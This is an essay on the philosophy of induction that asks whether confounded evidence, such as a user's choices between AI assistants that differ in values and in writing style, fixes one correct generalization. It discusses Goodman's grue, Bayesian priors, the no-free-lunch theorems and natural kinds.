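# Is there a correct generalization from confounded evidence?

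## Evidence that fits two rules equally well

Evidence is confounded when two features always vary together, so that it cannot show which one matters. People's choices are a common source of such evidence. Suppose a user repeatedly chooses between two AI assistants, one that avoids harm and writes formally and one that is fair and writes informally, and always picks the first. The next choice is between a harm-avoiding assistant that writes informally and a fair one that writes formally. A learner, whether a person or a computer program, has seen all the earlier choices and must predict this one.

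At least two rules fit every choice the learner has seen. The user may be choosing the assistant that avoids harm (the value rule) or the one that writes formally (the style rule). The two rules give opposite predictions for the next choice. This example follows a design that *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used to test language models.

A generalization is the rule a learner extends from observed cases to unobserved ones, so the value rule and the style rule are rival generalizations. A separating case is one in which the two features do not occur together and the rival rules predict different outcomes. The new pair of assistants is the first separating case. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one generalization over another that fits the evidence equally well. The term is not a criticism, since a learner without any inductive bias would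 have no reason to predict one choice over the other.

One could claim that only one of the two rules is the correct conclusion from the record, and that a learner who reaches the other has made a mistake. Philosophers have argued about claims of this kind since the eighteenth century.

### Hume's problem and Goodman's

An inductive inference goes from what someone has observed to what they have not. For example, people infer that because bread that looks a certain way has nourished them so far, the next loaf that looks that way will too. In 1739, David Hume asked what reasoning supports such an inference. Henderson reconstructs his argument as a dilemma in *The Problem of Induction*. The inference seems to rely on a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and an argument for that principle would have to proceed either by pure reasoning or from experience. Pure reasoning cannot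 establish it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes. An argument from experience would have to assume that the future will be like the past, which is what it was meant to prove. Hume concluded that custom, rather than reasoning, leads people to expect the next loaf to nourish them.

Hume's argument, if it is right, is a reason to worry about any prediction, so it gives no reason to prefer the value rule to the style rule. The user's tastes may change entirely tomorrow, and then both rules would be equally worthless as guides.

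The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a different problem, best known from a book of 1955. Choose some time *t* that is still in the future. Goodman then introduced a new predicate, "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) defines in a way that comes to this:

An object is grue if and only if it is either green and examined before time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*.

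Every emerald examined so far is green. Since *t* has not arrived, every one of them is also grue. The same stones are therefore instances of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But for an emerald first examined after *t*, the first rule predicts green and the second predicts blue. Emeralds would not have to change colour at *t*, though readers sometimes take the definition to mean this. If all emeralds were grue, some would be green and others blue, each keeping its colour throughout, and people would happen to have found only green ones before *t*.

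The oddness of the word can distract from the point, and Goodman had another illustration that does without it. That one piece of copper conducts electricity is some reason to think that all copper does. That one man in a room is a third son is no reason at all to think that every man in the room is a third son. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so the form cannot be what makes the copper inference a good one. Goodman called a predicate or rule projectible if people may properly extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones. "Green" is projectible and "grue" is not, or so nearly everyone thinks, and the riddle is to say what the difference consists in. (Goodman's own answer turned on which words people had used in their past predictions.)

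Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, contrasts Hume's problem with Goodman's. Hume asked what reason anyone has to expect observed patterns to continue. Goodman noticed that any body of observations contains indefinitely many patterns, which cannot all continue, so even someone who had answered Hume would still have to choose among them. If an oracle assured the gemologist that emeralds will go on as they have so far, the gemologist still wouldn't know whether to expect a green stone or a blue one, because each would continue the pattern under one description or the other. The learner in the running example is in the same position. The advice "expect the user to carry on choosing in the same way" is sound but doesn't help the learner, because choosing the informal harm-avoider and choosing the formal fair assistant are both ways of carrying on.

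Scorzato (2025) acknowledges in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that no answer to the riddle has won general acceptance in the seventy years since Goodman posed it, and then offers a new one. The difficulty also arises without invented words. Scorzato's example from working science is whether an instrument malfunctioned on a particular day. A scientist can make almost any theory fit almost any set of readings by supposing that the instrument malfunctioned on the right days, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of such suppositions.

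Unlike green and grue, value and style can be separated by a test now. Nobody can examine an emerald after *t* until *t* arrives, but anyone who can reach the user can offer the swapped pair and see which option the user chooses. Ashkinaze and colleagues produced thousands of swapped pairs. The confounding in the user's record comes from which assistants happened to be on offer, not from the definitions of the two rules, as it does with grue.

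But only someone who can ask the user a question has this advantage. A learner who has just the earlier choices is no better off than the gemologist. A swapped pair also decides only between these two rules. If the user takes the informal harm-avoider, that choice fits the rule "take the harm-avoiding assistant until the end of next year, and the fair one from then on" as well as it fits the value rule. A test to separate those two would have to wait until the year after next.

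### Why forty examples do no more than one

Probability theory gives the stalemate an exact form, which Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, works out for the emeralds. The prior of a hypothesis is the probability a learner gives it before seeing the evidence in question. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. It is easy to confuse the likelihood with the probability that the hypothesis is true given the evidence, which is the posterior, and which is what the learner is after. Bayes's theorem connects them:

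P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E the evidence. Now write the theorem out once for the value rule and once for the style rule, and divide the one equation by the other. The term P(E) is the same in both and cancels, leaving

P(value | E) / P(style | E) = [P(E | value) / P(E | style)] × [P(value) / P(style)]

The posterior odds of two rules equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. If both rules predict every choice the learner has observed, each gives the evidence a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio is also 1. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds, no matter how many choices the learner has observed.

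For example, a learner might start with a probability of 0.3 for the value rule and 0.7 for the style rule, and consider no other possibilities, so its prior odds are 3 to 7. It then watches the user choose a harm-avoiding, formal assistant over a fair, informal one 40 times. Both rules predict each choice equally well, so each likelihood ratio is 1, and so is their product. The learner's probabilities stay at 0.3 and 0.7, and would stay there after 40,000 such choices.

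A single case that separates the two rules does change their probabilities. Suppose the user is offered the swapped pair and chooses the harm-avoiding, informal assistant. Suppose also, allowing for slips and whims, that this choice has a probability of 0.9 if the value rule is true and 0.1 if the style rule is true. The likelihood ratio is then 9 to 1, so the odds for the value rule go from 3:7 to 27:7, and its probability rises from 0.3 to about 0.79. A second choice of the same kind would raise it to about 0.97. If the user had instead chosen the other assistant at the start, the probability of the value rule would have dropped to about 0.05.

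The forty confounded choices still don't favor either rule if we allow for slips. If the user follows either rule only nine times in ten, the probability of forty choices without a slip is about 0.015 under both the value rule and the style rule, so the likelihood ratio is still 1. This holds whenever the two likelihoods are equal, even if both are low.

Forty choices without an exception are evidence that the user is following a rule, but they don't favour one rule over the other. Suppose the learner also allows a 0.2 chance that the user has no rule and picks at random, and divides the remaining 0.8 in the old proportion, with 0.24 for value and 0.56 for style. A random picker would make these forty choices with a probability of less than one in a trillion. The evidence therefore all but eliminates random picking, and the probabilities of the two rules rise to 0.30 and 0.70, leaving the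 odds between them at 3 to 7. Sober shows that green emeralds likewise confirm both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and that if we measure confirmation by the rise in probability, the hypothesis with the higher prior gains more. Here style gained 0.14 and value 0.06, although none of the forty choices favoured style over value.

On the same figures, the forty choices make the value rule more probable but make the choice it predicts less probable. Before the evidence, the chance that the user would take the harm-avoiding, informal assistant from a swapped pair was 0.24 plus half of 0.2, which is 0.34. After the evidence it is 0.30. Sober gives a simpler case in which evidence makes a generalization more probable without making its prediction more probable. Two balls are drawn independently from an equal mixture of red and green. When the first turns out green, the probability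 that both are green rises from a quarter to a half, while the probability that the second is green stays at a half.

Two rules fit the evidence equally well only if they give it the same likelihood, and small differences add up over many choices. A learner might think that people hold to their values a little more steadily than to their tastes in prose, and so give each of the forty choices a probability of 0.95 under the value rule and 0.90 under the style rule. One such choice hardly matters, but forty give a likelihood ratio of about 8.7 and raise the probability of the value rule from 0.3 to about 0.79, as much as the one separating case did. Evidence that looks perfectly confounded can therefore move a learner who has definite views about how reliably people act on each kind of motive, because for that learner it is not strictly confounded. But those views did not come from the forty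 choices, and anyone who disputes the learner's conclusion can dispute them too.

So the generalization depends on what the learner assumes before seeing the evidence. *Gruesome predictions* (Neth, 2026) shows how much these assumptions matter, using two emeralds that can each be green or blue, which makes four possible sequences. Here, an emerald is grue if it comes first and is green, or comes second and is blue. One learner gives each sequence the same probability. A second gives the same probability to each possible number of green emeralds (none, one or two), and splits the probability of one green emerald equally between the two sequences that have one. A third does the same for the number of grue emeralds.

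| What the learner treats as equally probable | Green, green | Green, blue | Blue, green | Blue, blue | Chance of a second green after a first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Each number of green stones | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Each number of grue stones | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

All three learners begin by thinking green and blue equally probable for the first stone, and then see the same green stone. The learner who spread belief over numbers of green stones now expects another green one, the learner who spread it over numbers of grue stones expects a blue one, and the learner who treated every sequence alike has learned nothing about the second stone. Even if the first 99 of 100 stones were green, that learner would still give the last one a one-half chance of being green. As Neth puts it, a Bayesian's policy for making predictions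 is "already written into her prior". A learner can't avoid taking sides by treating all the possibilities equally, because there is more than one way of doing that, and the ways lead to different predictions.

For a learner that works by Bayes's theorem, then, the prior supplies the inductive bias. Other learners have no explicit prior, and may favour one rule because of the terms in which they describe the cases or the order in which they try out rules. They need some such bias to make a prediction about the swapped pair.

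None of this determines which prior a learner should have. Sober, who is not a Bayesian, dismisses the quick answer that a prior only expresses how plausible someone finds a hypothesis, because citing such a prior in the hypothesis's favour would be mere autobiography. He thinks that people who expect green emeralds rely on substantive theories about the world, which they may find hard to put into words, and that past observations alone cannot show that the two generalizations differ in probability. The identity doesn't settle whether he is right, but it does rule out defending a favoured generalization by pointing to the large number of confounded examples.

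### What "correct" might mean

Whether there is a correct generalization from the user's choices depends on what "correct" means. It could mean the rule that is true of this person, the rule that the evidence supports, or the rule that someone wants the learner to adopt.

The three questions can each have a different answer. Suppose the user is a solicitor who pastes the assistant's text into letters to clients. The solicitor has never considered whether one assistant avoids harm more than another, and would choose the formal one from any pair, so the style rule is true of the solicitor. The forty choices still do not support the style rule over the value rule, for the reasons above. The company that makes the assistant may nevertheless want it to learn the value rule from records of this kind, because it thinks an assistant that mistakes a concern about harm for a taste in prose is more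 dangerous than one that makes the opposite mistake.

In other cases too, a prediction can be true without being well supported, or well supported without being true. A gambler may guess the right horse from its name, and a careful forecaster may follow good evidence to a false conclusion. Goodman (1984) held that a valid inductive argument can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and that an induction using the wrong categories is invalid even if its conclusion is true. On that view, when the user is shown the swapped pair and takes the formal assistant, the choice shows that a learner who predicted it was right about the user, but not that the learner was entitled to the prediction.

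What someone wants the learner to adopt is a different kind of question again, because no fact about the user's past settles it on its own. Yablo (2011), in *The Kripkenstein Paradox*, separates two aspects of a related puzzle about understanding a word such as "green". A speaker's earlier grasp of the word is supposed to determine which new objects it applies to. It is also supposed to justify the speaker in applying the word to them, but that earlier grasp is just another fact about the world, and no "ought" follows from it. Likewise, a complete description of what the solicitor has chosen, and would choose from every possible pair, would leave open whether an assistant ought to adopt the solicitor's taste or disregard it.

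If the only aim is to predict what the user will do next, the wanted rule is the one that is true of the user. But a user who cares a great deal about harm may set up a tool to copy a tone of voice, and be annoyed if it infers a moral outlook instead. In that case the value rule is true of the user, but the user wants the tool to learn the style rule. The developer or an evaluator may want something else, which raises the further question of whose wishes count.

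Perhaps no simple rule even describes the user. The forty choices would look the same if the user liked harm avoidance and formality about equally, had never had to trade one against the other, and would hesitate over the swapped pair, then choose more or less at random. The user would still make a choice if offered that pair, but the learner could not tell from the choice alone whether the user already had a preference or formed one while choosing.

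## The view that no generalization is correct in itself

Relativists about generalization hold that evidence supports one rule over another only relative to something about the learner, such as a vocabulary, a prior or a set of assumptions. They can accept that the value rule or the style rule is true of the user, but they think that what the forty choices entitle a learner to conclude depends on the learner. They say the same about green and grue, though most people find the claim much harder to accept in that case.

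### Goodman's appeal to past practice

Goodman's solution to his own riddle is a version of this view. He called a predicate entrenched to the extent that people have projected it in past predictions. If two generalizations fit every case so far but conflict about future cases, and one uses a much better entrenched predicate, his rule is to project that one and discard the other. People have made many predictions about green leaves, paint and fruit, and nobody outside philosophy has made predictions about grue things, so "green" is projectible and "grue" is not. Predictions made with any word for the same class of things count, so French speakers' predictions about what is "vert" add to the entrenchment of "green".

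This can seem the wrong sort of answer, since it traces the fault in "grue" to what people happen to have done. A more natural complaint is that the definition of "grue" mentions a time, whereas "green" has nothing to do with time. Goodman met this complaint with another invented predicate. An object is bleen if and only if it is either blue and examined before *t*, or green and not examined before *t*. Anyone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" can then define the ordinary colour:

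An object is green if and only if it is either grue and examined before *t*, or bleen and not examined before *t*.

The definition works because a grue object examined before *t* is green, and so is a bleen object not examined before *t*. "Blue" can be defined in the same way. People who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", so they could make the same complaint about it.

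One could reply that we recognise a green stone by looking at it, but would need to know the date to recognise a grue one. This difference is real, but so far it concerns only how human eyes and languages sort stones. To use it as a reason to expect green emeralds after *t*, we would have to argue that things that look alike to us will continue to behave alike. That argument is itself an induction, and it depends on a projectible predicate as much as the one about emeralds does.

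Entrenchment therefore makes correctness relative to a community's history. If people had always projected "grue", then "grue" would be the entrenched predicate and "green" the suspect one. The past success of predictions about green things doesn't favor "green", because before *t* every such success was also a success for a prediction about grue things. (Versions of "grue" whose date has already passed have failed, but there is always a version with a later date.) Goodman did not think induction needed a deeper justification. In his view, people adjust their rules of inference to fit the inferences they accept, and give up inferences that break rules they are unwilling to change. An induction is justified if it conforms to the resulting rules.

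In the user's case, entrenchment rules out the strange hypotheses but gives no reason to prefer either of the two ordinary ones. Nobody has made a habit of projecting "takes the harm-avoiding assistant until the end of next year, and the fair one from then on". But people have long predicted one another's choices from both moral commitments and tastes, so neither rule has a much better entrenched predicate, which Goodman's test requires for choosing between them. Copy-editors might have projected tastes in prose more often, and priests might have projected moral commitments more often. If so, Goodman's test would entitle the two groups to different predictions from the same record.

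### Why evidence needs help

Goodman discussed only a handful of theories of confirmation, but Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, proved a more general result. Suppose that evidence sometimes objectively favours one hypothesis over another, whoever is reasoning. Suppose also that this relation treats all properties alike, meaning that the evidence favours neither hypothesis if exchanging some predicates for others turns each hypothesis into its rival and leaves the statement of the evidence equivalent to what it was. Titelbaum showed that such a relation never holds when the evidence and hypotheses are logically independent of one another, because there is always a language in which such an exchange is possible.

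Showing the symmetry between green and grue takes a specially constructed language, but plain English is enough to show it in the user's record. If we swap "avoids harm" with "writes formally", and "is fair" with "writes informally", the record still describes forty choices of a harm-avoiding, formal assistant over a fair, informal one, but the value rule and the style rule have swapped. Anything that favours one rule over the other must therefore treat moral properties differently from stylistic ones before the evidence comes in.

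Perhaps a learner could find out from experience which properties deserve this special treatment. But "moral properties deserve it" is a further hypothesis that no observation entails, so the learner would already need to know which hypotheses the observations favour. Titelbaum considers two ways out of this circle. People might know without any evidence which properties are special, or evidence might favour hypotheses without anyone being able to tell that it does. He recommends giving up the objective relation instead, and accepting that in most cases evidence favours a hypothesis only relative to features of the person who is reasoning. (Cases in which the evidence entails one hypothesis or refutes the other are exceptions.)

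### The no-free-lunch theorem

Computer scientists have a result of their own that relativists often cite. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, considered every procedure that takes a set of labelled examples and returns predictions for the remaining inputs. Suppose that all possible ways of labelling the inputs are equally probable, and that a prediction is simply right or wrong. Then for any two such procedures A and B, and any examples *d*,

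E(error on unseen inputs | *d*, A) = E(error on unseen inputs | *d*, B)

where E stands for the expected value. No procedure has an advantage over any other, including random guessing.

For example, in a slightly different version of the task, the user sees one assistant at a time and accepts or rejects it. Each assistant is either harm-avoiding or fair, and either formal or informal, so there are four possible assistants. The learner has seen the user accept the harm-avoiding, formal assistant and reject the fair, informal one. The user could accept or reject each of the other two, so four ways of labeling all the assistants fit what the learner has seen.

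| Rule the user may be following | Harm-avoiding, informal | Fair, formal |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if it avoids harm | accept | reject |
| Accept if it is formal | reject | accept |
| Accept if it has either feature | accept | accept |
| Accept only if it has both | reject | reject |

Any prediction rule must predict either "accept" or "reject" for the harm-avoiding, informal assistant, and whichever it predicts, exactly two of the four completions agree. The same holds for the fair, formal assistant. Averaged over the four completions, the rule is therefore right half the time about each unseen input. Randomizing doesn't change this, because a rule that predicts "accept" with probability *p* is right with probability *p* in two completions and 1 − *p* in the other two, which also averages one half. The calculation doesn't use the observed labels, so the result would be the same if the user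 had made different choices. It also holds for any number of unseen inputs, because half the completions agree with any prediction about any one of them.

The theorem applies even to methods that no scientist would give up. Cross-validation means holding back some of the data and choosing the candidate method that predicts it best, while anti-cross-validation means choosing the one that predicts it worst. Wolpert showed that the two do equally well on average over all possible labellings. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) observes that researchers often argue about a preference for simple or smooth hypotheses, but that nobody disputes the preference for testing on held-back data. A relativist can take this as another case of entrenchment. Testing on held-back data also doesn't help with confounded evidence. If we hold back twenty of the user's forty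 choices, the value rule and the style rule both predict all twenty correctly, so neither cross-validation nor anti-cross-validation can choose between them.

The obvious objection is that the labellings are not all equally probable. Wolpert says he uses the assumption of equal probability only as a tool and doesn't advocate it. He adds that wins and losses balance in the same way if we compare procedures across all possible probability distributions over labellings instead of assuming one. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that averaging evenly over all distributions makes the equal-probability assumption again, this time about distributions instead of labellings. The small case supports Schurz, since the even average of all distributions over the four completions gives each completion a probability of 1/4.

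The assumption is also far from neutral. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out that it amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned. It is the prior of Neth's learner, who gave every sequence of stones the same probability. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to grant this assumption, so they reject the conclusion that all learning algorithms are equally good.

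They do accept a weaker result, which needs no probabilities. For any procedure that works from data alone, there is a possible situation in which it does badly and another procedure does well. In the table, whatever pair of labels a learner predicts for the two unseen assistants, one of the four completions makes both predictions wrong, and a learner who predicted the opposite would get both right. This is enough for the relativist, because the learner can't use the data or logic to rule out being in that situation.

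### Justification relative to a model

Even so, Sterkenburg and Grünwald think many algorithms have a justification. They argue that a standard algorithm usually takes two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses that the user supplies. The model carries the inductive bias. We can then ask whether the algorithm does well with whatever model it receives, and often we can prove that it does.

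One common method is to choose the hypothesis in the model that makes the fewest errors on the data. If the model F contains a finite number |F| of hypotheses, and the *n* examples come independently from a single source, then the expected error rate of the chosen hypothesis on further cases from that source exceeds that of the best hypothesis in F by at most

√(log |F| / 2*n*)

whatever the source is like. With two hypotheses and forty examples, this is about 0.09. The reverse method, which chooses the hypothesis with the most errors, tends towards the worst hypothesis in the model in the same way.

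This lets the relativist call some reasoning bad. Suppose a learner considers only the value rule and its opposite, "take the assistant that does not avoid harm". After forty choices, the value rule fits all of them and its opposite fits none. If the learner still adopts the opposite, it has made a mistake by its own standards, and we can say so without settling which assumptions are correct.

But if the model contains both the value rule and the style rule, neither has made an error, so the method has to break the tie arbitrarily. The guarantee holds for either rule because it concerns further cases from the same source, which has never produced a swapped pair. If one learner's model contains only rules about values and another's only rules about style, they will make opposite predictions about the swapped pair, and neither will have reasoned badly from its assumptions.

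Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the choice of model still needs a justification, which may rest on earlier inductions with their own assumptions, and so on without end. They think it helps that the assumptions are local, so nobody has to defend the claim that nature as a whole is regular. A developer who knows that solicitors paste the assistant's text into letters has a specific reason to include rules about style in the model, and a colleague can dispute that reason with specific evidence. The argument can therefore make progress even though it never reaches an assumption that needs no justification. A thoroughgoing relativist would agree, and would add that two people who share no assumptions cannot have the argument.

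### Keeping score of the methods

Schurz hopes to avoid having to choose assumptions. A meta-inductive learner has access to the predictions of other methods, tracks how well each has done, and combines their predictions, giving more weight to the more successful ones. Over the long run, its success rate approaches that of the best method it has access to. This holds in every possible world, including worlds where methods that predict departures from past patterns do best. Copying whichever method is currently ahead has no such guarantee. Schurz therefore argues, without assuming that the world is regular, that a learner who wants to predict well cannot do better in the long run with the methods available.

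In the long run, meta-induction does better than some methods and never worse than any it can access, which seems to contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. Schurz explains that if all sequences of events are equally probable, the worlds in which meta-induction beats inferior methods have a total probability of zero, so they contribute nothing to the average even though there are infinitely many of them. He thinks we should not exclude those worlds in advance, because they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction can succeed. In the short run, meta-induction loses some accuracy because the learner needs time to find out which methods are good. Schurz considers this loss small, given that the learner does well in regular environments and avoids heavy losses in hostile ones.

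For the user's next choice, though, only short-run performance matters. A method that predicts by value and a method that predicts by style have identical scores after forty choices, so a meta-inductive learner that began by weighting them equally gives a probability of one half to the user choosing the harm-avoiding, informal assistant. Once the learner sees swapped pairs, the scores separate and it follows the better method. Meta-induction is therefore a sensible policy for a learner who will see many cases where the methods disagree, but it does not favor either method's prediction in the first such case. It also cannot distinguish the method that projects "green" from the one that projects "grue" before *t*.

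The learner could also use scores from other users, some of whom will have faced pairs that separate value from style. If the value method did better with those users, the learner has some reason to trust it here. But the learner has to decide which other users are relevant. The value method might do better among users in general and worse among solicitors, and the scores alone don't determine which group to use.

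### One rational attitude or several

Epistemologists have debated a closely related question. According to the uniqueness thesis, any body of evidence supports exactly one rational attitude to a given proposition, whether belief, disbelief, suspended judgment or a particular degree of confidence. Permissivists hold that some bodies of evidence support more than one. If the uniqueness thesis is true, relativism is false. But permissivism doesn't by itself imply relativism, since a permissivist can allow several priors about emeralds and still exclude every prior that favours "grue".

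The philosopher Roger White gave the best-known argument for uniqueness in a 2005 paper. Suppose that, given the forty choices, it would be equally rational to be confident that the user goes by value or to be confident that the user goes by style. A learner who knew this could take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random instead of weighing the evidence, since either belief would be rational. But a belief produced this way is arbitrary, and the learner has no reason to think it true. White concluded that the same evidence cannot make both beliefs rational.

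Permissivists answer that people weigh evidence by different standards, since they may have different priors or care more about avoiding error than about missing a truth. Nobody has shown that only one set of standards is rational, and a belief is not arbitrary for someone whose standards support it. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, which defends the opposite view, sets out the permissivists' point about the burden of proof. Uniqueness is a claim about all bodies of evidence, so a single permissive case would refute it. Proposed cases include belief in God, on some bodies of evidence, and a thought experiment by Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec in which people in a room share their evidence, reason by different standards, and know that everyone's standards are reliable. Someone in that room has good reason to trust their own reasoning over a random pill, even though others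 reason differently.

The pill, then, is a bad substitute for reasoning only if the reasoning is somewhat reliable. That condition is hard to meet for swapped pairs. A learner who always predicts by value and a learner who always predicts by style disagree about every swapped pair, and exactly one of them is right each time. Their success rates on these pairs therefore add up to 100 per cent, so they cannot both be reliable there. Both could have excellent records overall, but only because of pairs on which they agree. White's worry is therefore stronger here than in many of the examples that permissivists prefer, at least against a confident learner who has only the forty choices to go on.

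Uniqueness implies that only one attitude is rational, but not which one. Whether we should split our confidence evenly between value and style, as the symmetry of the record suggests, depends on how we count the possibilities. Suppose the formal assistant also wrote longer sentences, so that the forty choices fit a third rule, "take the one with longer sentences". If we divide our confidence equally among the three rules, the value rule gets one third. If we first divide it equally between values and style, and then divide the style half in two, the value rule gets one half. When the next pair sets a harm-avoiding assistant with short, informal sentences against a fair one with long, formal sentences, the two ways of counting give different predictions. A defender of uniqueness has to say that at most one of them is rational, and needs a further principle to say which.

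Real learners also know more than the forty choices. If a learner knows that four in five comparable users turned out to choose by value, its total evidence may well support 0.8 confidence in the value rule. Different background knowledge might favour the style rule. If the rational attitude is an even split, confidence in either rule is a mistake. Uniqueness is compatible with all three results, so it isn't enough on its own to show that "value" is the correct answer.

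### Someone who projects "grue"

The hardest case for the relativist is a person who has seen the same emeralds as everyone else and sincerely expects the ones first examined after *t* to be blue. Relativism about support doesn't make the colour of the stones relative, so if the person bets on blue and the stones turn out green, the bet is lost. But, as with the gambler and the careful forecaster, losing doesn't prove that the inference was bad. The person can also always switch to a version of "grue" with a later date, which fits everything observed up to then.

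The stakes are easier to see with a poison than with emeralds. Suppose a doctor concludes from years of records that a certain poison is deadly until the end of this month and harmless from then on. A relativist can try to stop this doctor as urgently as anyone else, because the relativist projects ordinary predicates and expects the patients to die. The relativist can also say that the doctor is wrong by standards that practically everyone shares. But the relativist cannot say that the doctor has overlooked something in the records, or has broken a rule that binds all reasoners whatever their assumptions.

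Many philosophers think this refutes the view. They think that the doctor's mistake doesn't depend on what other doctors do, and that if the whole profession reasoned the same way, the patients would still die. The relativist agrees that they would, but points out that this prediction also uses our own predicates, and that the doctor would reject it for the same reason as before. Neither side can persuade the other by citing more records.

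The record counts no more against the person who predicts the user's next choice from style than against the doctor. Their positions differ because people have a settled practice of not projecting predicates like "grue", but no such practice of preferring values to tastes when a person's choices fit both. A relativist who calls the style prediction an error therefore has to name the standard it violates, and can't assume that other people already accept that standard.

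## The view that the structure of the world picks the correct generalization

Realists about generalization think that the doctor who expects the poison to become harmless next month is wrong because of what the poison is. If the poison is cyanide, it kills by disabling an enzyme that cells need to use oxygen, and nothing in that process depends on the date. Realists hold that some ways of grouping things match real divisions in the world, and that evidence supports a rule only when the rule's groupings match those divisions. They disagree about what makes a division real, which matters for value and style.

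### Kinds, natural properties and clusters

In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", the American philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that a predicate is projectible if the things it applies to form a kind, meaning roughly that they resemble one another. He argued that people must be born with standards of resemblance, because otherwise they could never learn a first word. A child who hears "yellow" applied to a few objects can extend the word to others only if some of them already strike the child as similar. Quine thought natural selection had made these standards useful, since creatures that grouped foods and predators badly tended to die before they had offspring. By these standards "green" is projectible, because green stones look alike to us, but "grue" is not, because it groups green stones with blue ones.

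Quine treated inborn standards as open to revision. He pointed out that colour is prominent to the human eye but unimportant in physics, and that scientists often reject groupings based on appearance. A marsupial mouse, for example, looks like an ordinary mouse but is more closely related to a kangaroo. His appeal to evolution leaves a gap, because all the selection so far took place before *t*, so ancestors who grouped stones by "grue" would have survived just as well. Quine was using science to explain why people's inductions tend to succeed, and did not claim to justify induction to someone who doubts the science.

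David Lewis looked for the difference in the things themselves. In a 1983 paper he allowed that the members of any collection, however miscellaneous, share some property in a thin sense. But he held that only a few properties are perfectly natural, and that sharing one of those makes things genuinely alike. He expected physics to list these properties, probably including mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. "Green" needs a long definition, and "grue" needs a longer one, because it requires definitions of green and blue as well as a date. A speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen" can instead define "green" and "blue" in terms of those, but Lewis thought the world, not the speaker, determines the starting vocabulary. He also thought that naturalness helps to determine what people believe. In a passage quoted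 in Neth's *Random Emeralds*, he wrote that charitable interpretation attributes to people "a bias toward believing that things are green rather than grue".

Richard Boyd, who had biological species in mind, did not require the members of a kind to share any single property. Some tigers have three legs and some are white. Tigers form a kind because interbreeding, common descent and a shared course of development keep a cluster of properties together, so that anyone who finds some of the cluster in an animal has reason to expect the rest. Emeralds get their colour from traces of chromium or vanadium, which absorb other colours of light. That mechanism connects being an emerald with being green, and no mechanism connects a stone's colour with the date on which someone first examines it. (Gemmologists define emeralds as green, a fact that philosophers discussing the riddle politely ignore.)

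On Boyd's view, then, "grue" fails because of how emeralds happen to be, and it might work better in a different world. Neth imagines a world where green emeralds are lighter than blue ones and lie closer to the surface. Miners there would dig up green stones first and blue ones later, so something like "grue" would be a reasonable predicate to project.

### One crystal is enough

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton gives up the search for a general mark of good predicates. He argues that no rule of the form "some As are B, so all As are B" holds across all subjects, and that each good induction is justified by facts about its own subject. He calls this the material theory because the justification comes from the matter of an inference rather than its form.

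Norton's main example is Marie Curie's work on radium. Curie had to treat several tons of uranium ore residue and carry out several thousand crystallizations to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium, so hardly anyone had seen a crystal of radium chloride. Yet in her 1903 dissertation she stated without hesitation that such crystals look exactly like those of barium chloride, and in 1913 Ernest Rutherford reported the match as a general fact about radium salts. By the standards of a textbook on sampling, both generalized from far too few samples.

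They were not reckless, because chemists already knew a good deal about crystals. Around 1800 the mineralogist René Just Haüy had proposed that every crystalline substance consists of tiny identical units, which give it one characteristic form. Anyone who accepts this can argue as follows:

1. Each crystalline substance has a single characteristic crystal form.
2. This sample of the salt has form B.
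3. Therefore all samples of the salt have form B.

One sample is enough, and the argument is a deduction. More samples would only help to check that the chemist had not misread the first.

Haüy's principle turned out to be false. Carbon, for example, forms both diamond and graphite. Chemists of Curie's time relied on a weaker version, that each substance *generally* has a single form. This premise makes the inference inductive, and the risk is that the new salt is an exception. Curie's wording made her claim less vulnerable to such an exception. Radium and barium are chemically very similar, and chemists knew that similar substances tend to crystallize alike. If radium chloride had a second form, barium chloride probably had it too, in which case the claim that the two match would still be true.

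The background principle also determines which features of the sample generalize. Curie's crystals were all in Paris and she had prepared all of them, but nobody inferred that this was true of radium chloride in general. Shape does not generalize either. A grain of table salt may be a perfect cube, but salt grows as octahedra when urea is present. The samples share a crystallographic system, which crystallographers define by the lengths and angles of a crystal's axes. They took generations to find this way of describing crystals. Being a perfect cube is presumably as natural a property as any, so Norton concludes that restricting induction to natural kinds does not save the general rule. The restriction also becomes circular if we define natural kinds as those that support induction, as philosophers often do.

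For Norton, "all emeralds are grue" fails because no fact about emeralds licenses it. A defender of "grue" may try to redescribe the facts about chromium and light as well, until all of science is stated in grue-like terms. Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, replies with a dilemma. If the defender changes only the colour words, other facts still distinguish green from grue, and a theory of induction may use them. If the defender changes everything, making the two descriptions perfectly symmetrical, there is strong reason to think that they describe the same world in different notation. Physicists treat gravitational potentials this way, because adding a constant everywhere changes the numbers but not the motion of any planet. The two speakers then do not disagree about the next emerald, and anyone who insists that they do must appeal to a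 difference that neither can express.

Warren (2021) considers a more familiar difference between "green" and "grue". An examined green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue. The defender of "grue" can reply that the stone would have stayed grue and so would not have been green. Warren distinguishes two ways of understanding this reply and argues that it fails on both.

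### Background regularities in a learning machine

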